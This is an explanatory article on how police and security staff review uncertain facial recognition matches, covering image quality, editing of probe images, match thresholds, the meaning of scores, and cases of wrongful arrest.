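# Human review of uncertain facial matches in policing and security

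## How a face search works and where people check it

Facial recognition is software that estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to suggest who an unknown person might be. They submit a picture of that person, and the software compares it with stored photographs of people they can name. The sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, set up the first American police system in 2001. By 2016 more than 240 agencies were searching it about 8,000 times a month, as Clare Garvie (2023) recounts in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, an article for the journal of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Every police force in England and Wales now runs such searches too.

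Police policy in both countries generally requires a person to compare the two faces and decide whether they match before the software's result can lead to an arrest. This check matters most when the face in the picture is covered, distant or blurred, which is also when people find faces hardest to compare.

### From a photograph to a score

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, breaks the process into three stages. The software first finds the face in the image. It then extracts features and turns them into a template, which is a list of numbers. Finally, it compares that template with those of other photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. One common measure treats the two lists as arrows in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them, so arrows pointing in nearly the same direction score close to 1.

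The numbers in a template represent whatever patterns developers found work best for finding similarities. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, explained in a 2022 position paper that the eyes, nose and mouth affect these patterns but don't correspond to them one-to-one. A high score therefore comes without a list of matching features, so whoever checks the result has to compare the faces by eye from scratch.

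### One comparison or millions

This score has two uses. In verification, a person claims an identity and the software makes one comparison to check it, as when a phone checks its owner's face or an airport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. In identification, nobody claims an identity, and the software compares one face with many. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a public guide from the British government, places police use in this one-to-many category.

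In an invented example, a shop's camera films a man stealing a bag. Police use software to compare a frame from the footage (the probe image) with five custody photographs (the gallery). The software reports a photograph as a possible match if it scores above a threshold, which police have set at 0.60.

| Gallery photograph | Similarity score | The man in the footage? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.81 | No |
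| B | 0.74 | No |
| C | 0.58 | Yes, but eleven years younger |
| D | 0.33 | No |
| E | 0.12 | No |

The software returns A and B in a candidate list, ranked by score. Both are false positives, meaning different people reported as the same person. C is a false negative, because the software had two images of the same man and failed to link them. A reviewer is anyone who checks the output by eye, whatever their training. Reviewers can still reject A and B, but they cannot recover C, because they never see his photograph. A reviewer may well accept A, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without giving enough weight to contrary evidence.

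The 0.81 does not mean an 81 per cent chance that A is the thief. A and B are different people, so at most one of them can be the thief, and their probabilities could not total more than one. The two scores, 0.81 and 0.74, total 1.55. Garvie repeats a comparison between a 75 per cent score and an eyewitness who is 75 per cent sure. That comparison is wrong about what the score means, though it may help a lawyer argue for disclosure.

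Real galleries hold many more than five photographs. The Police National Database, which British forces share, holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Each extra photograph could show the right person or a stranger who looks like him.

### Who uses it, and when the check happens

British police search faces in three ways, and the person checking works under quite different conditions in each.

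Retrospective search starts after a crime, with a stored image from CCTV, a doorbell camera, a phone video or social media. Police forces in England and Wales run over 25,000 of these searches a month on the national database, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), which has the same title as the guide. The reviewer works from images, and no suspect is there waiting.

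Live facial recognition runs on video of people walking past a camera, often mounted on a police van. The gallery is a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or courts, missing, or vulnerable. When a passing face resembles someone on the watchlist, the system sends nearby officers an alert with both pictures, and an officer decides whether they match and whether to approach the person. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live systems as of March 2026, and live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces there in 2024. Scotland and Northern Ireland have only retrospective search.

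In the remaining kind of search, an officer photographs someone with a phone app and searches for a name on the spot. South Wales and Gwent police use the app, and London's Metropolitan Police is running a trial. It is meant to identify people who cannot or will not say who they are. *Police use of facial recognition* describes a drunk man who could not speak and had no documents. Officers identified him and took him home. An officer using the app can compare the photograph with the person in front of them, which someone reviewing CCTV cannot do.

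Security work outside policing uses the same methods. Passport gates do verification. Immigration Enforcement, which is a Home Office command rather than a police force, plans to expand live searches at British ports to find people who have breached deportation orders. SWGDE lists asset protection and access control among the uses outside law enforcement, which covers shops, offices and venues. British police also park their own facial recognition vans outside concerts, where an officer checks the alerts. A shop that runs its own system has to use its own staff as reviewers.

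### The official sequence for a stored image

Retrospective search has the most complete written sequence of steps. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of slides by a Canadian psychologist, lists five: obtain a probe image, submit it to a database, let the algorithm find candidates, have a person review the list, and have a second person verify the choice. Fitzgerald presents them alongside a draft on investigative leads from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidance for people who compare faces. The report to the investigator and the investigation itself come after these steps.

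The table shows who does what. The British column follows the government's guide and factsheet. The American column follows Garvie and is less precise because practice varies by agency.

| Step | England and Wales | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the probe image | Police investigating the crime | An officer, often with several frames to pick from |
| Search | A trained operator, against custody photographs | An officer or analyst, against booking or driver's licence photographs |
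| Review the candidates | The same operator | Usually whoever ran the search |
| Second check | The investigating officer | Depends on the agency |
| Report the lead | The operator, to the investigating officer | The searcher, often with a printed disclaimer |
| Investigate | The investigating officer | The detective on the case |

Some American agencies get help from a shared centre. For instance, the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* covers a programme that supports police inside and outside Indiana.

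In the British column, the investigating officer makes the second check. The officer wants the case solved and already knows that the operator has found a match, so the check is hardly independent.

The best recent British example of a detailed procedure is *Handling facial image search requests from within the Home Office*, which the Home Office (2026) reissued on 28 August 2026. It governs border, immigration and passport fraud officers who want to search passport and immigration photographs, but does not bind police forces.

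An officer must first try every other reasonable way of identifying the person. On a request form, the officer confirms that they have done this and that they have approval from a manager, normally of Senior Officer or Senior Executive Officer grade. One form covers one investigation and may include a few related images, such as frames from a single CCTV camera. Staff at the Passport Office or the Immigration Fingerprint Bureau then decide whether the search would be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and they must explain a refusal. If they go ahead, they either report no match or send back the possible matches with names, dates of birth and other details. "No match" means only that the staff could not match this image, so the person may still be in the database.

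The requesting officer then judges whether the faces match, and at least one other officer must also compare the images. Both sides keep a record for up to six years of who requested the search, when, whether anyone authorised it and the result. If a returned photograph turns out to show someone irrelevant, the officer must delete it immediately.

This is much more than many American agencies write down, but the officer who wanted the search still decides whether the faces match. The Home Office has withheld parts of the document, and the published text does not require the second officer to look without knowing what the first one concluded. The document requires officers with direct access to the immigration system to show that they are skilled at matching faces, but does not require this of those who receive results by request.

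### A lead, whoever has checked it

This process produces an investigative lead, which is a suggestion of whom to investigate, not evidence of identity. Police bodies in the United States and Britain state this rule in nearly the same terms. The Michigan State Police print at the top of each report that it is neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the factual basis American police need for an arrest. The New York Police Department's patrol guide has a similar warning. According to Fitzgerald, FISWG's draft would make a disclaimer compulsory. The British government's factsheet describes a match as "only ever one piece of intelligence".

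According to SWGDE, a trained human comparison describes how far the features correspond. Like a software match, it does not give a positive identification. So a reviewer's agreement does not turn a lead into proof. Proof requires corroboration, which is evidence that links the person to the offence and does not come from the face match. In the invented case, the stolen bag in A's flat would count, but a detective's opinion that both pictures show the same man would not, because it only repeats the comparison. According to Garvie, the only further step the detective took before Nijeer Parks was wrongfully arrested was to compare the pictures in this way.

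### Reviewers and examiners

People who compare faces professionally distinguish several jobs. The clearest definitions come from the *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), a draft by OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards. The guide calls these jobs roles because one employee may fill more than one.

A facial assessor makes a quick comparison under time pressure, at a port of entry or in the street with a mobile system. A facial reviewer generally works through a candidate list to produce leads or intelligence. A facial examiner rigorously compares the images feature by feature to reach a conclusion that is often used in court. By these definitions, the British operator who searches the national database does a reviewer's job, and the constable who answers a live alert does an assessor's.

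OSAC recommends similar training for reviewers and examiners. Both should be proficient in the basics, the tools and the processes. Examiners should also be proficient at presenting evidence in court, while reviewers need only be competent at it. OSAC adds that agencies should consider hiring examiners with a relevant degree or substantial experience. However, Garvie found that most American jurisdictions required no training or certification for the people reviewing candidates, and the International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic identification, offers no certification in the discipline.

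A larger difference is whether another person verifies the first opinion. Under OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), which was still on NIST's list of standards in August 2026, this rarely happens in assessment, may happen in review, and should happen in examination. Documentation also increases from assessment to examination. Most police searches fall under review, so the second check that Fitzgerald lists as a step is optional for them under OSAC's guide.

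### Where the uncertainty comes in

A face search starts with the probe image. Blur, a bad angle or a surgical mask leaves the software and the reviewer with less to compare, and an officer with ten frames has to choose one. Many American systems also let the officer edit the image before the search, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the original face from what the edit added. NIST (2026) warns about generative AI tools that make a poor image look sharper. Under OSAC and FISWG standards, the final opinion must be based on the original image.

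The gallery may not contain the right person, in which case every candidate is wrong, including the top-ranked one. Even if it does, the person's photograph may be years old. The threshold then determines which candidates the reviewer sees, as it did for C.

Reviewing the results is difficult because the reviewer is choosing among faces that the software selected for their resemblance to the probe. Each candidate's arrest history is sometimes on the same screen, and a second reviewer often knows the first one's answer. Garvie notes that American police often do not mention facial recognition when they apply for an arrest warrant, so the judge may not know how they got the suspect's name.

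That leaves the investigator to decide how much corroboration is enough, which depends on how reliable the lead was. Researchers have tested algorithms extensively and have also tested people comparing faces. Garvie wrote in 2023 that no study had comprehensively tested the two together as police use them.

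## Deciding whether an image is good enough to search

In 2021 the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents the heads of large American police forces, advised agencies to have an expert judge whether a probe image shows enough of the face to be worth searching. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) discuss that advice in *Peepers & Pixels*, a study of how well people recognise small faces.

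The image has to show enough of the face for the software to find the right photograph and for the reviewer to tell the right person from someone who looks similar. Software can often work with a smaller face than a person can, so it may find the right man from an image that is too poor for a reviewer to confirm him, or to reject the stranger ranked above him.

### How defects damage a comparison

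Most image defects cause false negatives. The software makes a template from whatever is in the picture, and blur or a covering changes the numbers in that template. This usually makes it less like the person's own custody photograph, and also less like everyone else's, whose scores were already low. Suppose the right man would score 0.78 on a clear frame and a stranger 0.30. A blurred frame might lower these to 0.52 and 0.25. With the threshold at 0.60, the clear frame would return only the right man, and the blurred frame would return neither of them.

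Lower scores don't protect against false matches if the search has no threshold. A search for the fifty most similar photographs returns fifty however bad the probe image is, even if none of them shows the right person.

Defects can raise false positives when they make different faces look alike. For example, images of two people in similar masks will match across much of the face. A probe with very little detail may also produce a generic template that is fairly close to many people's. Merino and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavy blur or very low resolution increased false positives in searches.

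Masks, hands, hats and sunglasses hide part of the face. NIST (2020), the American standards institute, drew digital masks on travel photographs and ran existing algorithms on them. One algorithm's rate of failing to verify the right person rose from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent, and another's rose from 1 to 43 per cent. False positives stayed level or fell slightly, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered by masks*. But NIST found that most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches when both photographs showed masks. Custody photographs normally show bare faces, so this risk is greater for a shop that builds its gallery from its own camera stills.

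These were one-to-one comparisons, as Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) state in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, so the figures are not error rates for police searches. But they show how much algorithms differed, so an agency could not have assumed that its own product handled masks as well as the best one did.

Blur spreads each point of the face over its neighbours. A person walking across the view at 1.4 metres a second moves 5.6 centimetres during a 1/25-second exposure. That is nearly the distance between the eyes, so the two eyes smear into each other. A 1/500-second exposure would reduce the movement to less than 3 millimetres, but it needs much more light.

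Recorders compress video to save space, which removes fine detail without reducing the number of pixels, so the size of an image does not show how much detail it has lost. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Keval and Sasse in which 80 untrained people compared good photographs with CCTV stills. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 18 per cent as video quality dropped. Participants found the features inside the face less clear, particularly on darker skin, and relied on external features.

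A steep camera angle makes comparison harder because most gallery photographs show the face from the front. A ceiling camera shows more of the forehead or hat and less of the eyes, and it makes the distance from nose to chin look shorter. Software can allow for some of this, but neither the software nor the reviewer can compare a part of the face that appears in only one picture.

Poor lighting removes the differences in brightness that make features visible. In a dark image the eye socket, eyebrow and cheek may be almost the same shade, and in an overexposed one they may all be white. Cameras often lengthen the exposure in the dark, so dark images tend to be blurred as well.

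A sharp, pleasant-looking picture can still work poorly for face recognition. *ViT-FIQA* (2025), a paper on software that rates face images, gives a covered face and an extreme pose as possible reasons.

### How distance and lens determine the pixels between the eyes

The usual measure of a face's size in an image is the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils. It depends on the width of the image in pixels, the distance to the person and the angle that the lens covers:

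pixels between the eyes = (eye spacing × image width in pixels) ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the lens angle))

Adults' pupils are about 0.063 metres apart. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across, fitted with a wide 90-degree lens, covers a strip 6 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres. That gives 320 pixels per metre, or about 20 between the eyes. With a 30-degree lens, the same camera covers only 1.6 metres at that distance, which gives about 75 pixels between the eyes.

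| Distance from camera | 90-degree lens | 30-degree lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 60 pixels | 226 pixels |
| 3 metres | 20 pixels | 75 pixels |
| 6 metres | 10 pixels | 38 pixels |
| 12 metres | 5 pixels | 19 pixels |

These figures are for someone facing the camera. Turning the head 45 degrees reduces the apparent distance between the eyes by about 30 per cent.

Merino and colleagues collect several standards. OSAC wrote in 2025 that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. International and American standards put the boundary between low and high resolution at 50 pixels, and a European CCTV standard sets a minimum of 25. With the wide-lens camera, the distance between the eyes drops below 64 pixels when a person is about 95 centimetres away and below 25 at 2.4 metres. A shop might reasonably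 choose that lens to see a whole aisle but get no searchable images of the people in it.

Enlarging the picture afterwards does not help. The enlarged copy has more pixels between the eyes but no more information about the face.

### An experiment with synthetic faces

Photographing thousands of real people at every angle and level of blur is hard. For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) instead generated faces with StyleGAN3, a program that makes realistic pictures of people who do not exist. A second program, FairFace, labelled the faces by race and sex. After removing images of children and images that caused errors in the pose editor, they had 44,438 faces.

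The researchers drew a gallery of 167 faces with roughly the racial composition of the United States, then drew 167 probe images, 83 of which had a match in the gallery. They degraded the probes by changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution, one at a time. They searched the gallery with ArcFace, a well-regarded open-source algorithm, at its developers' recommended threshold. They repeated the whole procedure 256 times.

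The software missed more true matches as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. Changes in brightness and contrast had less effect on misses. False positives were most common when images were close to their original quality and generally fell as the damage increased, although low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't list them in a table. The highest false negative rate was about twenty times the highest false positive rate.

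Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that both types of error increase as images deteriorate, but their own results contradict this for false positives. Those results also seem to conflict with the search tests cited by Merino and colleagues, in which blur and low resolution could increase false positives. The difference may come from the galleries, thresholds or algorithms, and it would be unwise to assume that a poor image is safe to search just because poor quality usually lowers scores.

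Errors also differed by race and sex. False positives, where the software suggests the wrong person, tended to be more common for Black people, particularly Black women, and were often least common for white men. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse. False negatives, where the software misses the right person, were generally more common for Black and Asian women, and those gaps widened as the images got worse. On badly degraded images, Black women and white men differed more in false negatives than in false positives.

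Tests on real photographs support part of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's results for good and medium-quality images. Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. NIST found much smaller differences in false negatives. NIST has no comparable measurements for surveillance stills, so the evidence for a widening gap in misses comes mainly from the synthetic faces.

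The experiment's absolute error rates are a poor guide to police work. Each true match compared a synthetic picture with an altered copy of itself, whereas police compare photographs taken on different days and often in different years. The Police National Database is also about 100,000 times larger than the experiment's gallery of 167, so far more strangers could score highly. On the other hand, the researchers forced the software to process images even when it could not find a face, which probably increased the misses.

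The synthetic faces may also have affected the racial differences. Only about 5 per cent of the generated faces were labelled Black, and Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may produce a narrow range of faces. If it made Black women look more alike than they really do, the experiment would exaggerate their false positives.

Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless argue that face recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on the worst images. Their comparison table lists a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent for face recognition and 0.1 per cent for fingerprint comparison. But the face recognition figure is poor evidence about searches with blurred CCTV stills, because it comes from one-to-one tests on good photographs, where NIST sets the threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate.

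### What people can recognise in a small face

Merino and colleagues tested the human part of the process by showing 320 pairs of faces to 100 university students and employees with no training in the task. The pictures were police mugshots of Black and white men. One picture in each pair was at full resolution. The researchers shrank the other until it had 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels between the eyes, then enlarged it for display.

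In half the pairs, both pictures showed the same man. The researchers chose hard pairs, using ArcFace to find strangers who looked alike and pictures of the same man that looked different. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The researchers then ran ArcFace on the same pairs.

| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's average certainty | ArcFace correct |
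| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points between 30 and 10 pixels, but certainty fell by only about 2. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the face was large enough to judge.

Merino and colleagues conclude that people were at chance level at 10 pixels and below it at 5. However, the scoring appears to count "unsure" as wrong, which would understate the accuracy of people who did choose an answer. Based on the certainty figures, at most 29.3 per cent of answers at 5 pixels could have been "unsure", so people who chose an answer were right at most 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. At 10 pixels they could have been right up to 66 per cent of the time, so they may still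 have done somewhat better than chance.

These results show no sharp resolution limit. Human judgement is plainly useless at 5 pixels and very weak at 10. Even at 30 pixels, above the European CCTV minimum, participants failed to give the right answer for a third of the pairs. The pairs differed at each resolution, so some of the small changes from one row to the next may reflect harder or easier faces.

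Training helps less than one might hope when an image is very poor. In a study by Norell and colleagues, summarised by Merino and colleagues, 17 forensic experts were 94 to 99 per cent accurate on the best images but only 45 to 54 per cent accurate on the worst. The study measured the resolution of the whole picture, not the distance between the eyes, so it does not give a pixel limit for trained reviewers either.

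The software did much better than people between 30 and 10 pixels. At 5 pixels it did very badly, accepting 21 of the 32 pairs of different men as the same person, but only 6 of the 32 true matches. Oddly, it accepted strangers more often than true matches, and the paper does not explain why. The result suggests that software can be unreliable at very low resolution, but the test used too few pairs, all chosen to be hard, to give a general error rate.

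The results between 30 and 10 pixels matter most for the decision to search. ArcFace's 95 per cent accuracy is not enough reason to search with a 10-pixel face, because the reviewer who receives the candidates may be close to guessing. That accuracy was also measured by comparing single pairs of well-lit, front-facing mugshots, which is much easier than searching millions of photographs with a CCTV still. An agency that relies on human review to catch mistakes should accept only images that its reviewers can compare reliably.

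### What NIST tests now

Many of the accuracy figures vendors advertise come from NIST tests. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low search error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots collected with an attendant's help, and warned that accuracy would decline in other circumstances. The one-to-many test was still running in August 2026, when the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its latest result.

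Even a modest change in conditions makes errors much more common. The best algorithm for mugshots had an error rate about 18 times as high when it matched kiosk pictures with visa photographs, missing about one true match in 30, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Searching with a picture of a hooded man across a car park is much harder still, because a traveller at a kiosk is close to the camera and usually cooperating.

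NIST's one-to-one test includes some harder images, though these are still official travel photographs. In March 2026, the categories included kiosk pictures and faces turned at least 45 degrees, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

NIST's separate video test is the closest match to police footage. NIST designed the 2024 edition to include cameras more than 300 metres away, steep downward views and crime-scene footage from places such as convenience stores. The second round of submissions closed on 3 September 2024 (NIST, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024), and Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) presented the project the following April in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*. An agency that wants evidence about its own cameras should ask the vendor for its results in this test, because a mugshot ranking cannot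 replace them.

NIST also tests software that rates an image's quality before anyone searches with it. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* sets the threshold for 15 accurate recognition algorithms so that they miss 1 per cent of true matches, then discards the 1 per cent of images that the quality software rates worst. If the software were perfect, it would pick out the images that caused the misses, and no misses would remain. In practice, some images with good ratings still cause misses. The software is better at finding the very worst images than the worst 5 per cent.

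Biometric Update reported in September 2025 that these ratings are improving gradually (*Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume*). But NIST tests them more narrowly than police need. It uses border and kiosk pictures, and its specification dropped unconstrained "wild" photographs from the benchmark (NIST, 2022). The test also measures how well a rating predicts missed matches, so a good rating does not mean that the candidates are right or that a reviewer could tell them apart.

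Software that reports individual defects may be more useful to an officer, because it gives a reason to look for a different frame. NIST tests whether programs can detect defects such as covered faces, motion blur, compression, poor exposure and turned heads. NIST (2024) found that every program it tested had some success. However, detecting a mask is much easier than recognising the person behind it, so a program's success at detecting masks is little evidence that it can recognise masked faces.

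### Refuse the image, find another or combine several

Refusing an image means giving up a possible lead, and the crime may remain unsolved, but accepting a bad one can do far greater harm to an innocent person. Police in the United States arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody could have expected a reliable identification from that picture. Police had at least two chances to avoid the arrest, because they could have refused the image or declined to arrest him without corroboration.

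The officer can often find a better frame. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes 100 pictures of someone who crosses its view in four seconds. If that person walks from 6 metres away to 3, the number of pixels between their eyes doubles. The officer can look for the moment when the person is closest, facing the camera and not moving quickly, and can check other cameras nearby.

The officer should choose the frame before seeing any candidates. Searching with frame after frame until a promising face appears raises the risk of a false match, because each search is another chance for a stranger to match. If two frames from the same camera return the same man, this only weakly supports the match, because both frames may have the same shadow or distortion.

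Combining frames can recover detail that no single frame shows clearly. Software lines up the faces and averages them, which cancels some of the random noise in dark footage. Averaging 16 frames reduces this noise to about a quarter of its level in a single frame. Averaging cannot reveal a mouth that a scarf covers in every frame, and a small error in lining up the faces adds blur. The officer also has to be sure that every frame shows the same person, which can be hard in a crowd.

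### What editing adds

Most American police agencies edit the probe image after choosing a database and before running the search, according to Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use*. Some edits only make recorded information easier to see, while others add new information to the face.

There is a reasonable case for modest correction. Cropping the picture and turning it upright do not change the facial features. Brightening can be as simple as multiplying every pixel value by one number and adding another, which is a common method. For example, doubling the values and adding 50 turns 12, 24, 36 and 48 into 74, 98, 122 and 146. This increases the differences between the shades, and every feature still comes from the original picture.

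Even a modest correction can lose information. Pixel values stop at 255, so brightening an image can turn pixels with values of 110 and 120 both pure white, erasing the difference between them. Sharpening can also make compression marks look like wrinkles or scars. Cuellar and colleagues found that low contrast could produce many false positives, so correcting it might help, but they tested only degraded images, not corrected ones. An officer who makes a modest correction should keep the original and record the settings.

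The New York Police Department went much further in changing probes, using techniques that detectives in its Facial Identification Section had described in presentations and training material by 2018. To close a suspect's open mouth, they searched Google for a "Black Male Model" and pasted the model's lips over the suspect's. They replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet. They mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and used a copying tool to create a missing cheek and chin. In another case, they merged photographs of two people who looked similar.

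The algorithm processes pasted lips as if they were the suspect's own, so they can raise the score of a stranger with a similar mouth and lower the suspect's score. A reviewer who checks the original image, as the standards require, may still miss the mistake because the original doesn't show the part of the face that the detective filled in.

The department also used 3D modelling software to turn faces towards the camera. Where part of the face was hidden, the software estimated it from the visible part and the measurements of an average face. The result can look like an ordinary mugshot, and nothing in it shows which parts are estimated. Generative AI tools that sharpen a blurred face have the same problem, since they add plausible detail that the camera did not record.

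In April 2017 New York detectives searched for a suspect using a photograph of someone else. A shop camera had filmed a man apparently stealing beer, but his face was pixelated and partly hidden, and the search returned no useful match. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a good photograph of Harrelson they had found online. They picked out a candidate they believed was the suspect, and police later arrested him for petty theft. The same unit also searched with a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

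Even a perfect algorithm could not have made this search sound. The scores measured how much each candidate looked like Harrelson, and only a detective's impression of a poor image linked Harrelson to the thief. Two people can both resemble an actor without looking much like each other. The man police arrested may have been guilty, but the search provided hardly any reason to think so. The first search had already given a useful result by finding no good match, and the detectives could have stopped there.

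### A checklist for accepting or refusing an image

The pixel limits below combine the published standards with the results from Merino and colleagues. They are a cautious starting point, not an official rule.

1. Confirm that the image shows the person under investigation, and save the original file. Refuse sketches, lookalikes and faces made from more than one person.
2. Count the pixels between the pupils before enlarging the image. With 64 or more, continue. With 25 to 63, continue only if the face is otherwise clear. Below 25, look for a better frame, and refuse the image if there is none. At about 10 or below, refuse it even if the software accepts it.
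3. List the parts of the face that are visible. If a mask, hat, hand or pair of sunglasses hides so much that a reviewer could not rule out a similar-looking stranger, refuse the image.
4. Check for blur and compression by looking for the edges of the eyelids, nostrils and lips. If they run together, try a frame in which the person is moving less.
5. Check the angle. If the camera sees mainly the top or side of the head, look for another camera or a moment when the person looks up.
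6. Check the light. If brightening the whole picture brings out recorded detail, keep both versions and note the change. If the features are solid black or white, editing cannot restore them.
7. Refuse any edit that adds, replaces, mirrors or guesses part of the face. Search with the unedited face or not at all.
8. Before the search, ask someone who has not seen any candidates whether the image shows enough to reject the wrong person. If the answer is no, do not run the search.
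9. If the image passes, write down its remaining defects and send that note to the reviewer and the investigating officer with the original picture.

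## Setting the match threshold and the length of the candidate list

An agency can limit search results by setting a match threshold or a maximum number of candidates, such as ten or 200. Many systems use both.

The shop theft example shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.55 would add the thief, C, to the list but keep the two strangers, A and B. Raising it to 0.85 would remove both strangers and leave the list empty. No threshold returns C alone, because both strangers score higher than he does. Raising a threshold never increases false positives or reduces false negatives.

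### When the offender is not in the gallery

A system that always returns ten candidates shows ten wrong people whenever the gallery has no photograph of the offender, and that list looks much like one that includes the offender. This must happen often when the gallery consists of custody photographs, since it includes only people the police have detained.

A system with a threshold returns no candidates when every score falls below it. Over three days in November 2025, a live camera at the port of Holyhead compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no alerts, according to the official data in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. A system that always showed its best match would have given officers 2,038 faces to check. Someone on the watchlist may still have passed the camera and scored below the threshold.

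### Testing the software behind the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) provides the best public measurements of the trade-off between the two errors. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

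The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some pictures imitated custody photographs. Others were taken with the type of phone officers use or an ordinary digital camera, or were the volunteers' own selfies. Nearly all were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which is far better than most CCTV. The gallery held about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs of about 116,000 people, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

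The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with another photograph of the volunteer in the gallery. With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of them and second in two, and could not process the remaining image. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's photograph removed, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

| Threshold | Searches that missed a person who was in the gallery | Searches for an absent person that returned someone |
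| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 let the system find the right person in another 7 per cent of searches and added few false positives. Lowering it again to 0.70 added less than 1 per cent, and nearly a third of searches for someone not in the database then returned at least one stranger. With images this good, there is little reason to go below 0.80. The last column understates the reviewer's work, because a search that returns ten strangers counts the same as a search that returns one.

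### Why an "85 per cent match" is not an 85 per cent chance

A score of 0.85, like A's 0.81 in the shop theft example, is not a probability. Developers can use any scale. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test of the software that will replace Cognitec, scores ran from about 1,000 to 19,000.

Turning a score into a probability requires knowing how often true matches get that score, how often strangers get it, and how often the offender is in the gallery. The Cognitec results provide the first two. The table below sorts 1,000 hypothetical searches by the top candidate's score, assuming the offender is in the gallery for 200 of them.

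| Top candidate's score | Right person | Stranger | Chance that it is the right person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 or more | 184 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 11 | 1.6 | About 87% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 3.2 | 20 | About 14% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 1 | 83 | About 1% |

On these assumptions, a candidate scoring 0.86 is about six times as likely to be the right person as one scoring 0.84, even though the scores are almost the same. If the gallery had held the offender in only 10 of the 1,000 searches, the chance that a candidate in the 0.85 to 0.90 band is the right person would fall from 87 to about 22 per cent. The table would also be wrong for CCTV stills, because true matches score lower when the image is poor.

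The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and comparing one with the other gave scores typical of true matches. The software never mistook one for the other in the test. But if only the innocent twin were in a police gallery, even a very high score could point to the wrong person.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch, summarising a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, says some officers have treated the score as entirely accurate and made no further enquiries. An agency could reduce this risk by hiding the score from the investigating officer, or by reporting how often candidates with similar scores turned out to be correct matches.

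### Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes

Each photograph in the gallery gives a stranger another chance to pass the threshold. If each comparison has a small chance *p* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* photographs is:

chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For small galleries, this rises almost in proportion to *N*. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory's 2023 test of NEC's live software found one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6. A watchlist of 1,000 should therefore give about one per 60,000 people.

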